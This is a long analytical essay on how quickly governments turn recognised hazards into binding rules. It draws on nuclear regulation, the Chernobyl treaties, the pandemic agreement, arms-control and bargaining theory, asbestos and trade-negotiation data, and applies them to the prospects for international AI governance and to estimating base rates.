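The AEC handled emergency cooling in much the same way. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a nine-inch model of a reactor core, let the cooling water escape and pumped in emergency water. About 90% of that water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, whose core is 144 inches long, so the test did not show that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from Congress. It had also been moving money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the breeder programme.

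In June 1971 the AEC issued interim cooling rules, which some of its own scientists doubted. The hearings on them took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages, but led to only small changes. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new law on environmental reviews.

Walker and Wellock argue that the AEC took safety seriously and often imposed requirements that companies opposed, but considered getting reactors built more urgent. The most damaging details in this section come from books by Walker, Wellock and Mazuzan, although all three worked for the AEC's successor, the NRC, and might be expected to sympathize with the AEC.

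The conflict of interest was obvious early. After the Detroit dispute, congressional staff studied whether to split the AEC and decided against it, mainly because there weren't enough qualified people for two agencies. Congress voted for the split in 1974, about 18 years after the dispute began. Critics of nuclear power wanted a tougher regulator, while President Nixon, facing an oil crisis, wanted one that would license plants faster.

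### Too strict to build anything

People who think the regulator became too strict often point to cost. Walker and Wellock compare two New England plants. Yankee Rowe's owners applied in 1956, got an operating licence in 1960 and spent about $39 million on 175 megawatts. Seabrook's owners applied in 1973, got their licence in 1990 and spent over $6 billion on 1,150 megawatts. Per megawatt, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much, or roughly five times after adjusting for general inflation.

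In 1994, a consultants' report for the industry's main lobby group called the NRC's practices a "serious threat" to nuclear energy. The industry had an obvious interest in making this case, but Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, partly agreed and said the agency might be causing more costs than safety justified. In 1997 the NRC required an extra water-spray system in a new reactor design, although risk calculations suggested that the design was safe enough without it.

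The timing makes it hard to blame the rules written after Three Mile Island for the halt in reactor orders, because American utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before the accident. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors already under construction. The Option Space points out that the NRC approved no new reactors until 2012, but for most of that time nobody was applying. Some utilities may have decided against applying because they expected the process to be very difficult. Walker and Wellock think its complexity was a major deterrent, and by the late 1980s the NRC was trying to combine the two licences into one.

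Early prices also made nuclear plants look cheaper than they were. General Electric and Westinghouse sold their first big plants at fixed prices to win customers, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Utilities then ordered reactors several times larger than any they had run. Construction permit reviews did get longer, from an average of about a year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970, but over the same period the AEC's caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by only 50%. The delays were probably due more to a shortage of reviewers than to excessive caution.

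Strict regulation probably did raise costs and discourage some projects, especially after 1979, but the record here doesn't support blaming it for the whole collapse. The two complaints are also connected. The AEC let companies start building before it had settled the main safety questions, so some of the answers came when plants were already half finished and expensive to change. By being secretive, the AEC also lost trust that might have shortened later licensing fights.

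The American government is now trying to loosen the rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations completely, with final versions due within 18 months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The next month he dismissed an NRC commissioner, the first time a president had removed one. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a 2026 review by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues of five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, recommends more targeted changes.

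## Why some rules took months and others decades

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material drifted over much of Europe. The Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Exactly five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding treaties. One requires countries to warn others of a nuclear accident, and the other sets out how they can help each other after one.

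No treaty on ozone, nuclear weapons or biological weapons came close to that speed. But a frightening disaster doesn't always make governments act fast. Chernobyl also led to a third treaty, on reactor safety, that took eight years to adopt, and Covid-19 led to one that still bound nobody six years after the outbreak.

### Two treaties in five months

Much of the speed came from having the IAEA already in place. Both sides in the Cold War belonged to it, and its staff included nuclear specialists and lawyers who could draft treaties. Governments therefore did not have to argue about where to meet or whose experts to trust.

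The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ordered work on two treaties on 21 May 1986, 25 days after the Chernobyl accident. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Soviet specialists explained the accident to other countries at a separate meeting that began on 25 August. The drafters could finish before that meeting because the treaties covered what a country does after an accident and did not address the causes.

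The negotiators after Chernobyl also had earlier work to build on. The IAEA's members had tried to write a treaty on emergency assistance in the mid-1960s but gave up. After Three Mile Island, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands proposed another attempt. The agency expected a treaty to take a long time, so it first published voluntary guidelines, on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) calls the four months of negotiation after Chernobyl unprecedented. That is fair, but the notification treaty came seven and a half years after Three Mile Island and about twenty years after the first attempt.

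The last stages were designed to be short. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three countries, compared with 65 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and took effect 30 days after the third consented. A country could consent by signing, without ratifying. At least three must have done so almost immediately, because the treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986. The assistance treaty followed in February 1987.

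The duties are also light. A country that has an accident must say when and where it happened, what kind it was and how much radiation might cross the border. The list of facilities covers reactors, fuel plants and waste sites but doesn't mention weapons, and countries can choose whether to notify others of accidents outside the list. They can also opt out of the rules for settling disputes.

The IAEA made drafting much quicker once governments wanted a treaty, but it couldn't create the political will for one. The agency existed in the 1960s and in 1979, when no treaty came. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, which got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, its members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Governments that wanted to ban landmines in the 1990s, by contrast, negotiated a treaty in 14 months, largely outside the existing disarmament forum.

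### Eight years for the reactor safety treaty

Chernobyl also raised the question of how safely countries run their reactors, which most governments had considered their own business. Ships and aircraft cross borders and had long had binding international safety rules, but a power station stays in one country. Fallout over Scandinavia greatly weakened that argument for leaving reactor safety to each government.

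Even so, the IAEA's members did not endorse the idea of a safety treaty until 1991. By then communism had fallen in Eastern Europe, and *New Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019) mentions the ageing reactors there as a safety concern. Experts from more than 50 countries wrote a draft, and 84 countries adopted it without a vote on 17 June 1994, according to the IAEA.

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) also set stricter conditions for entry into force. It needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries with a reactor that had run. This kept the treaty from taking effect only among countries that had nothing to regulate, but it also let the countries with the most to lose control the timing. The convention entered into force in October 1996.

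The treaty took a long time but requires little of its members. NTI notes that it covers only civilian power plants and has no verification provisions. Member countries report on their own safety, and the other members review those reports.

The accident and the agency were the same for all three treaties, so neither can explain why the third took nearly 20 times as long to adopt. The treaties' requirements probably explain more of the difference. A duty to report accidents requires almost nothing of a country until it has one, while a safety treaty applies every day to plants that are already running. Governments may also have felt less pressure once they could point to two treaties. More than half of the third treaty's eight years passed before anyone had a mandate to negotiate it.

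### Covid-19 and the pandemic agreement

The Covid-19 pandemic was a far bigger shock than Chernobyl. Officially reported deaths exceed 7 million, and estimates of the full toll range from 19 to 36 million. The pandemic harmed every country, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had already existed for more than seventy years. Yet its members did not agree to negotiate a treaty until December 2021, almost two years after the WHO declared an emergency, and did not adopt the Pandemic Agreement until May 2025.

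They left the hardest part for an annex, which is supposed to set up a system in which countries share samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria and receive a share of the vaccines and drugs that companies make from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, which was due in May 2026, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications. The United States has stayed out. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes important parts of the agreement, including fair access to vaccines and long-term funding, as missing or non-binding.

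| Treaty | Shock | Shock to mandate | Shock to adoption | Shock to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 25 days | 5 months | 6 months |
| Assistance | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 25 days | 5 months | 10 months |
| Nuclear safety | Chernobyl, April 1986 | About 5 years | 8.1 years | 10.5 years |
| Pandemic agreement | WHO emergency, January 2020 | Nearly 2 years | 5.3 years | Not in force by March 2026 |

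Wilkinson and colleagues blame the poor international response to Covid-19 on disputes about where the virus came from, distrust of experts, a weak WHO and competition for vaccines. By contrast, nobody could seriously dispute where the Chernobyl fallout came from. Unlike the Chernobyl treaties, the pandemic treaty also has to divide something valuable, since poorer countries want vaccines in return for their pathogen samples.

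WHO members have moved faster when they could revise existing rules. They revised the binding International Health Regulations within about two years of the 2003 SARS outbreak, and amended the regulations again in 2024, a year before adopting the new pandemic treaty.

### When a crisis leads to a rule

The political scientist John Kingdon explained policy changes with three "streams" that mostly develop separately. People come to see something as a problem, specialists work out solutions, and politics becomes more or less favourable as leaders and the public mood change. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a while, and people with a proposal waiting can push it through.

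Chernobyl fits this well, because the fallout was a clear problem and the existing guidelines offered most of a solution. The politics also helped, because Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to make the Soviet Union more open and publicly supported an international system for nuclear safety. When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, nobody had written the guidelines, and so little radiation escaped that other governments saw no international problem to solve.

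Kingdon's scheme is much easier to apply afterwards than beforehand, which is also a weakness of Guest's risk awareness moments.

Wilkinson and colleagues compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and Covid-19 to try to work out which crises create an opportunity to act. They identify four factors: whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has recognized authority to act, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' interests align. The financial crisis met these conditions best. It hit all the major economies at once, economists broadly understood how it spread, and central banks could act immediately.

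WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Very little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with authority over the problem.

The financial crisis, their best case, is weaker evidence about binding rules than it looks. It led to a stronger G20, the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III standards for banks, but none of these is a treaty, and Basel III binds banks only where countries write it into their own law. The clearest binding result was a national law, the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in July 2010, less than two years after the worst of the crisis.

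Governments do make lasting international rules without a crisis, but they seem to do so mostly when the rules require them to give up little. No biological attack prompted the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before scientists reported the ozone hole. The treaties on Antarctica and outer space didn't follow disasters either. Wilkinson and colleagues also write that such rules rarely come from foresight alone, which seems too strong given these examples.

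### Why governments hold out for better terms

A government can want a treaty and still delay it for years. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) describes how countries first have to bargain over which of many possible deals to make, and then have to keep each other from breaking it.

Political scientists had long argued that cooperation is easier when countries expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a country that cheats can expect its partners to retaliate. Fearon accepts this but points out that the same expectation also makes bargaining harder. If a deal will last for decades, slightly better terms are worth a lot, so each side has a reason to hold out and hope that the other gives in first. Countries may therefore spend longer arguing over treaties that will work better.

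In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the important concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the next big dispute over farm subsidies, American and European negotiators let similar deadlines pass three times. Deadlines the negotiators set for themselves had almost no effect.

Fearon explains the early Cold War arms race in the same way. In June 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production forever. He saw this as bargaining power that the United States shouldn't give up without getting much in return. Both countries were spending heavily on the arms race, but Dulles expected the Soviets to give in first.

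Fearon's argument may help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed so quickly. Neither side expected to enforce it, so neither had much reason to spend years on the details. The Montreal Protocol was enforceable but easy to revise, which also made it easier to accept imperfect terms at the start. Both explanations extend the argument beyond Fearon's own cases, and the one for the Biological Weapons Convention is especially easy to construct in hindsight.

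### Why inspections are hard to accept

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) focuses on the security risk of inspections. Inspections could remove the need for rivals to trust each other, but inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating can usually also see other things, such as where its defences are weak. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the rival could use it to attack.

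Their model has one country that might secretly build weapons and another that watches it. If the first country lets nobody in, a deal can hold only when

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret building succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other country detects an attempt that has not succeeded yet. S is what the two countries save by having a deal, G is what the cheat would gain from new weapons compared with its position after the deal collapses, and k is the cost of building them. δ is a number just below 1 that makes future gains count slightly less than present ones. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

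As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, and ignore δ. The expected gain from cheating is 3. If the rival detects 20% of failed attempts, the expected loss is 2.8, which is less than the gain, so the deal fails. If the rival detects 30%, the expected loss rises to 3.7 and the deal can hold.

Inspections raise τ, which helps, but they also improve the inspecting country's position in any later conflict with the country it inspects. If they improve it enough, the inspecting country does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned, so the other country refuses to let inspectors in.

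Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors had good reasons to visit the palaces where he slept. The CIA had agents in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect him, after it had given up the weapons, and that American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

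Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty did not want them to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms themselves. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited visits. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

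Politics also mattered in arms control. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. It argues that political upheaval in a rival country can make a deal more likely, because other governments become less certain of the rival's intentions and may find a deal worth the risk if inspections are strong. Gorbachev's rise is an example.

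Fearon thinks the dispute over terms was a bigger obstacle to agreement in the 1950s than inspection was, while Coe and Vaynman find the inspection problem in almost every Cold War negotiation. There is good evidence for both views. Dulles was clearly holding out for better terms, but a 1951 CIA report warned that thorough inspections would expose American secrets. Khrushchev later told an American diplomat that an inspector could no more leave secrets alone than a mouse could leave cheese. Fearon concedes that studying negotiations can't settle the question, because countries that think a deal is unenforceable may never start serious talks.

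### Seven factors in four cases

These theories and the four main cases suggest seven things that make a binding rule come sooner.

| Factor | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm with a clear cause | Scientists measured the hole before they agreed on its cause | Hiroshima left no doubt, but control still failed | No attack prompted the treaty | Licensing came before any major accident, and accidents sped up later rules |
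| Harm across borders | CFCs from any country thinned everyone's ozone | Fallout and war would cross borders, but each side saw its own bombs as protection | Disease could spread back to the attacker | Governments saw accidents as domestic until Chernobyl |
| An existing institution | UNEP ran the talks | The UN commission of 1946 was new, but by 1968 the IAEA could inspect | The Geneva committee had just finished the NPT | The AEC already employed reactor experts |
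| Available substitutes | DuPont knew of some but had stopped developing them | Allies could rely on American or Soviet protection, but the superpowers had no substitute | The United States had nuclear weapons instead | Companies needed none, because licences let them build |
| Few producers | A few chemical companies made most CFCs | One country had the bomb in 1946 and five by 1964 | Few countries had programmes, but many had suitable laboratories | No private company owned a reactor when licensing began |
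| Low military value | CFCs had very little | Nothing had more | American officials saw little, and Soviet ones disagreed | Power reactors had some, but bomb plants stayed outside licensing |
| Easy verification | Governments could count what factories produced | One enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors | Negotiators found it too hard and left it out | Regulators could enter the plants |

Most of these factors were favorable for ozone and nuclear power, and nearly all were unfavorable for the Baruch Plan. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this pattern less neatly, because its negotiators finished quickly by leaving out verification. A difficult factor can therefore lead to a weak rule instead of a late one, which dates alone don't reveal. The partial test ban and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which lacks inspections, are other examples.

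With seven factors and only four cases, almost any result can be explained after the fact, and we can't tell from these cases alone which factors matter most. The cases also aren't a fair sample. Writers on AI tend to choose famous hazards that ended in a famous rule, and Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three crises because the responses to them differed. Statistical studies of many treaties can test some of the factors, but not all.

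### Where AI falls on the list

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works find similarities, such as civilian and military uses and the possible scale of the harm. They also list many differences. AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments disagree about its danger more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

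The small number of producers is the best reason to expect quick rules. A few companies make the advanced chips, a few more run the big data centres, and nearly all of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so two governments could in principle regulate most frontier AI development. Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling chips roughly as countries control uranium.

But those two governments are rivals, and each sees its companies as a national advantage. The companies are also richer than any CFC maker was. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest computing companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and compare it with about €1 billion for enforcing the European Union's AI Act. The number of producers may not stay small either. Unlike uranium, a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it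 behaves, can be copied by anyone once the developer releases them.

AI's military value is mostly a reason to expect slow rulemaking. AI can guide weapons and help plan attacks, and some officials expect the most advanced systems to give one country a lasting lead. Daley argues that a country that expects such a lead has no reason to accept monitoring. The more hopeful reading is that AI is many technologies. Most scholars in Hatz's review don't consider the competition as a whole an arms race, and negotiators might separate out the parts that armies care about less, as Britain separated biological weapons from chemical ones in 1968.

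The two readings differ most on verification. Large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide, and chips might record how much computing they have done without revealing what they computed. Daley considers a fairly modest deal in which the United States and China declare very large training runs in advance, which would warn each side without limiting either. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker suggesting that checks on AI could become about as manageable as past nuclear checks if researchers prepare the methods early and concentrate on hardware.

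However, chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to its models' weights and training methods. Coe and Vaynman describe a very similar problem, but here access could expose commercial secrets as well as military ones. Daley adds that better AI would help inspectors spot cheating but also help them work out secrets from whatever else they see.

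The form an AI disaster would take is harder to predict. If AI systems shut down power grids in several countries, the damage would be visible and would cross borders, like fallout. Investigators might still argue for months about whether to blame the model, the company using it or an attacker, and the companies would hold most of the evidence. A disaster that hurt one great power and spared the other could make the two powers less willing to cooperate, which is why Wilkinson and colleagues emphasize harm that falls on everyone equally.

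The UN has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and several countries have AI safety institutes that test models and work together. None of these has what the IAEA had in 1986: both rivals as members, its own experts and lawyers, and a board that could order a treaty draft within a month. Many writers have proposed an IAEA for AI, but most of the studies Hatz reviewed express doubt that copying the agency would work, partly because the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

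The availability of substitutes is the hardest factor to judge for AI. Nothing replaces a technology with so many uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that governments want to limit military uses of such technologies without losing the civilian ones. But a rule might not need a substitute if it covered only the few most powerful systems, because people could keep using all the others.

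How long AI rules take will therefore depend heavily on what they require. A treaty that made countries report serious AI accidents to each other would require little of them until they had one, and a crisis might produce it in months if a draft already existed. A treaty that made the leading developers stop or slow down would need both hard bargaining and intrusive inspection. The reporting treaty would also do much less. The 1986 conventions set out when countries must warn their neighbours about a nuclear accident, but did not require them to run safer reactors.

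## Turning the cases into a base rate

Forecasts of how long something will take often start with a base rate, meaning what usually happened in a group of similar past cases, called a reference class. For binding rules, the base rate would be the usual lag between two of the six dates. The four main cases compare as follows.

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | American nuclear power |
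|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | June 1974 | July 1944 | No single date | No single date |
| Official recognition | Mid-1975 | November 1945 | June 1925 | June 1947 |
| Formal proposal | 1981 | October 1958 | July 1969 | Spring 1954 |
| Signature or enactment | September 1987 | July 1968 | April 1972 | August 1954 |
| Entry into force | January 1989 | March 1970 | March 1975 | August 1954 |
| Operative control | July 1989 | February 1972 | None | May 1956 |
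| **Lags in years** | | | | |
| Warning to recognition | 1 | 1.4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Recognition to proposal | About 6 | 12.9 | 44.1 | About 7 |
| Proposal to signature or enactment | About 6 | 9.7 | 2.8 | About 0.3 |
| Signature or enactment to entry into force | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Entry into force to operative control | 0.5 | 1.9 | More than 51 | 1.7 |
| Recognition to operative control | 14 | 26.2 | More than 101 | 8.9 |

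The nuclear weapons column follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it counts from the Irish proposal of 1958 and not from the Baruch Plan.

The four cases took about 9, 14, 26 and more than 101 years to go from official recognition to operative control. The median, about 20 years, is a poor estimate of how long governments need.

### Why four famous cases are a poor sample

Four cases make a very small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all the hazards that governments have ever recognized, each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median. There would then be a 12.5% chance (2 × ½⁴) that all four fell on the same side, which would put the true median outside the range of 9 to more than 101 years.

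These four cases are famous ones rather than a random sample. They leave out hazards that an agency dealt with in six months, which makes governments look slower than they are, and hazards that governments worried about for a while and then left alone, which makes them look faster. We can't determine from four cases which of these errors is bigger.

The cases also overlap. The same Geneva committee negotiated the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention within four years of each other, and the same two superpowers had to agree to both, so the two treaties provide somewhat less evidence than two independent cases would.

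### What larger samples add

Researchers began timing large numbers of negotiations only fairly recently. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, wrote that systematic work on the subject was "seriously lacking". They assembled data on 170 multilateral agreements, including how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal.

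*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) used data on 168 agreements to test what makes talks take longer. A first proposal from an intergovernmental organization was associated with longer talks on security agreements and shorter talks on other subjects.

The Chernobyl treaties fit the second half of this finding, since the IAEA's board started them and governments finished them in four months. The first half is harder to interpret because international organizations may tend to take up security problems that governments have already failed to settle among themselves. In that case, the organizations aren't causing the delay. For AI, the result suggests that a treaty on reporting accidents and a treaty limiting military systems could need different sponsors.

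The clearest numbers come from trade. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched newspapers and newswires for the dates when governments announced that talks would begin and when they announced a deal, often weeks or months before signing it. The average gap between the two announcements was 28 months.

Moser and Rose then estimated how various features of the talks changed the chance of a deal at any given moment, among talks still going on. Two features slowed things down a lot:

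- Doubling the number of parties cut the chance by about 36%.
- Talks between countries in different regions had about half the chance of talks between neighbours.

Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. Whether the United States or the European Union took part made no clear difference.

An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the advantage of only two parties, though they are on different continents. A global treaty would be more like the worldwide trade rounds. In 1947, 23 countries finished the first of these in six months. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s had 102 participants and took just over six years, and the Uruguay Round had 123 and took seven and a half. The Doha Round started in 2001 and was still unfinished more than ten years later, when Moser and Rose wrote that their results left them "feeling depressed" about its chances. Rounds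 with more countries didn't always take longer, since 38 countries needed only seven months at Torquay in 1950–51, while 26 needed 22 months in the Dillon Round a decade later. Later rounds also covered much more than tariffs, so the number of countries can't explain all of the increase in length.

Bargaining also seems to take longer when the agreement is meant to last longer. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, that bargaining took twice as long when the agreement had no end date as when it had one or was otherwise short-term. Fearon's theory predicts this pattern. But governments may also choose short agreements for easy subjects, so adding an end date to a difficult treaty wouldn't necessarily halve the bargaining time.

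Twenty-eight months is probably optimistic for any demanding treaty limiting advanced AI. Governments have negotiated hundreds of trade agreements and usually start from the text of the last one, but such a treaty would be new to all of them. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 trade negotiations and found that democratic governments became reluctant to commit when a deal went well beyond what they had accepted before. Newer subjects such as services, investment and intellectual property caused particular trouble.

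### A century for asbestos

These studies all measure how long negotiations took. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) also covers the years before negotiations began. It collects 14 histories of hazards to workers, the public and the environment. Contributors were each asked to date the first credible scientific warning and the main actions that followed.

Asbestos is one of the worst cases. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women working in asbestos textiles. Britain introduced the first dust regulations in 1931, after a government study found that two thirds of workers with 20 or more years in the industry had the lung disease asbestosis. Britain adopted a complete ban only in 1998, and the European Union followed in 1999, giving its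 members until 2005 to comply.

So the lag from warning to binding rule was either 33 years or 100, depending on which rule you count. The shorter figure is quite misleading. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that the 1931 regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and that officials prosecuted only twice under them before 1969. The regulations did not protect people who installed asbestos, who were often at greater risk than factory workers. Britain had a binding rule for those 37 years, but it controlled very little in practice.

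The delay was partly due to the disease itself. Asbestos can take 10 to 40 years to make someone ill, and factories were gradually getting less dusty, so evidence of harm reflected conditions decades earlier and companies could say that things had improved since. A doctor made this argument to a British government inquiry in 1906, and others repeated it for most of the century. One Dutch estimate is that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, by which time scientists broadly accepted that it caused the deadly cancer mesothelioma, instead of in 1993.

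The European Environment Agency's histories can't be used to work out how typical this lag is, because the editors chose well-known hazards that governments had at one time wrongly considered harmless. Averaging the delays would probably overstate the usual one. Many of the contributors had also taken part in the events they described, as the agency acknowledges. Greenberg, for example, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The histories are still good evidence that a lag of several decades can happen even in rich countries with competent inspectors.

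The editors did look for cases in which governments had acted on a warning that turned out to be wrong. They invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found no suitable examples.

### How many alarms were false

The agency returned to this question in a second volume. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged cases of overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk.

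Only four of the 88 passed. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the science on another third was still unsettled. In other cases, regulators had never acted, or critics had considered only one of several dangers.

The best-known of the four is the American swine flu campaign of 1976. In January a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed tens of millions of people, and within about two months experts recommended mass vaccination. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. The other three concerned a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, slow approval of irradiated food, and extra corn planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did not return.

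Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count shows that critics of regulation have used many bad examples, but estimating the share of regulations that were unnecessary would require starting from a list of regulations. They started from a list of complaints, and four of the 88 held up. Their test for a false alarm is also demanding, since scientists can rarely show with much confidence that something is safe, and some of the unsettled cases may yet prove to be false alarms.

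The base rate should include false alarms, because a fair reference class would cover every warning that looked credible at the time. If a warning faded after two years of research and no rule followed, the government was right to wait. Anyone who studies only the hazards that proved real will miss these cases and count all caution as delay.

### The treaties nobody signed

The studies of negotiations also have a gap. Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments signed, so talks that collapsed after six years don't affect their average.

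Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, used press releases, archived government websites and leaked diplomatic cables to list 68 attempts by the United States or Canada to negotiate a trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. Konken counted an attempt as failed if the parties had not met for at least 18 months and had no stated plan to meet within the next year. By that standard, 46% failed. Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, put the failure rate for the two countries' investment treaty negotiations at 33%.

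The failed talks lasted an average of 37 months, compared with 22 months for talks that succeeded or were still active. Canada spent 113 months negotiating with four Central American countries before giving up and pursuing a deal with Honduras alone. Failed talks also involved more parties, about ten on average compared with about three for the others.

Nearly all the failed negotiations ended before there was anything to sign. Only the Trans-Pacific Partnership, among the agreements in the dataset, was signed and then left unratified. Changes of leader caused many of the failures. When Justin Trudeau took office in Canada, for instance, his government halted talks with Japan after seven rounds and with India after ten.

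These rates may not carry over to AI. Konken attributes many of the recent failures to tariffs already being low, which meant governments lost little by walking away. They could lose much more by failing to agree on AI. On the other hand, several of the leaders who started negotiating an AI treaty would probably leave office before it was finished.

Canada's talks with four small European countries are also a known exception to the 18-month cutoff, since they stopped for six years and then produced an agreement. Stalled talks are awkward to include in an average because it is often impossible to tell whether they have ended for good. Leaving them out makes the wait look too short, and so does treating them as if they had just finished.

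### Counting unfinished cases

Statisticians call an unfinished case "censored", because they know only its minimum length. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They often use the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each case for as long as it was observed.

The method moves forward in time and stops whenever a case finishes. At each stop, it takes the number of cases still waiting just beforehand (n) and the number that finish at that point (d). The share of cases that keep waiting is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated chance that a case is still unfinished after a given time:

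S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every stop up to time t

As an illustration, take seven proposals and time them from formal proposal to signature. Four are finished:

- the Chernobyl notification treaty, 0.4 years
- the Biological Weapons Convention, 3.7 years
- the Montreal Protocol, 4.4 years
- the NPT, 9.7 years

Three of the cases are unfinished as of December 2026. Governments have spent 13 years discussing rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. They set up a group to add verification to the biological weapons ban 32 years ago, and Baruch proposed international ownership of atomic energy 80 years ago.

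| Years since proposal | What happens | Cases waiting just before | Calculation | Share still unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All seven begin | 7 | | 100% |
| 0.4 | Chernobyl treaty signed | 7 | 1 × 6/7 | 86% |
| 3.7 | Biological weapons treaty signed | 6 | 0.857 × 5/6 | 71% |
| 4.4 | Montreal Protocol signed | 5 | 0.714 × 4/5 | 57% |
| 9.7 | NPT signed | 4 | 0.571 × 3/4 | 43% |
| 13 | Autonomous weapons leave the count, unsigned | 3 | No change | 43% |
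| 32 | Biological verification leaves the count, unsigned | 2 | No change | 43% |
| 80 | International ownership leaves the count, unsigned | 1 | No change | 43% |

The median wait is the first point at which the share of cases still unsigned falls to half or less, which is 9.7 years for all seven cases. For the four finished cases alone, the median is halfway between 3.7 and 4.4, or about 4 years. Leaving out the failures therefore makes the typical wait look less than half as long.

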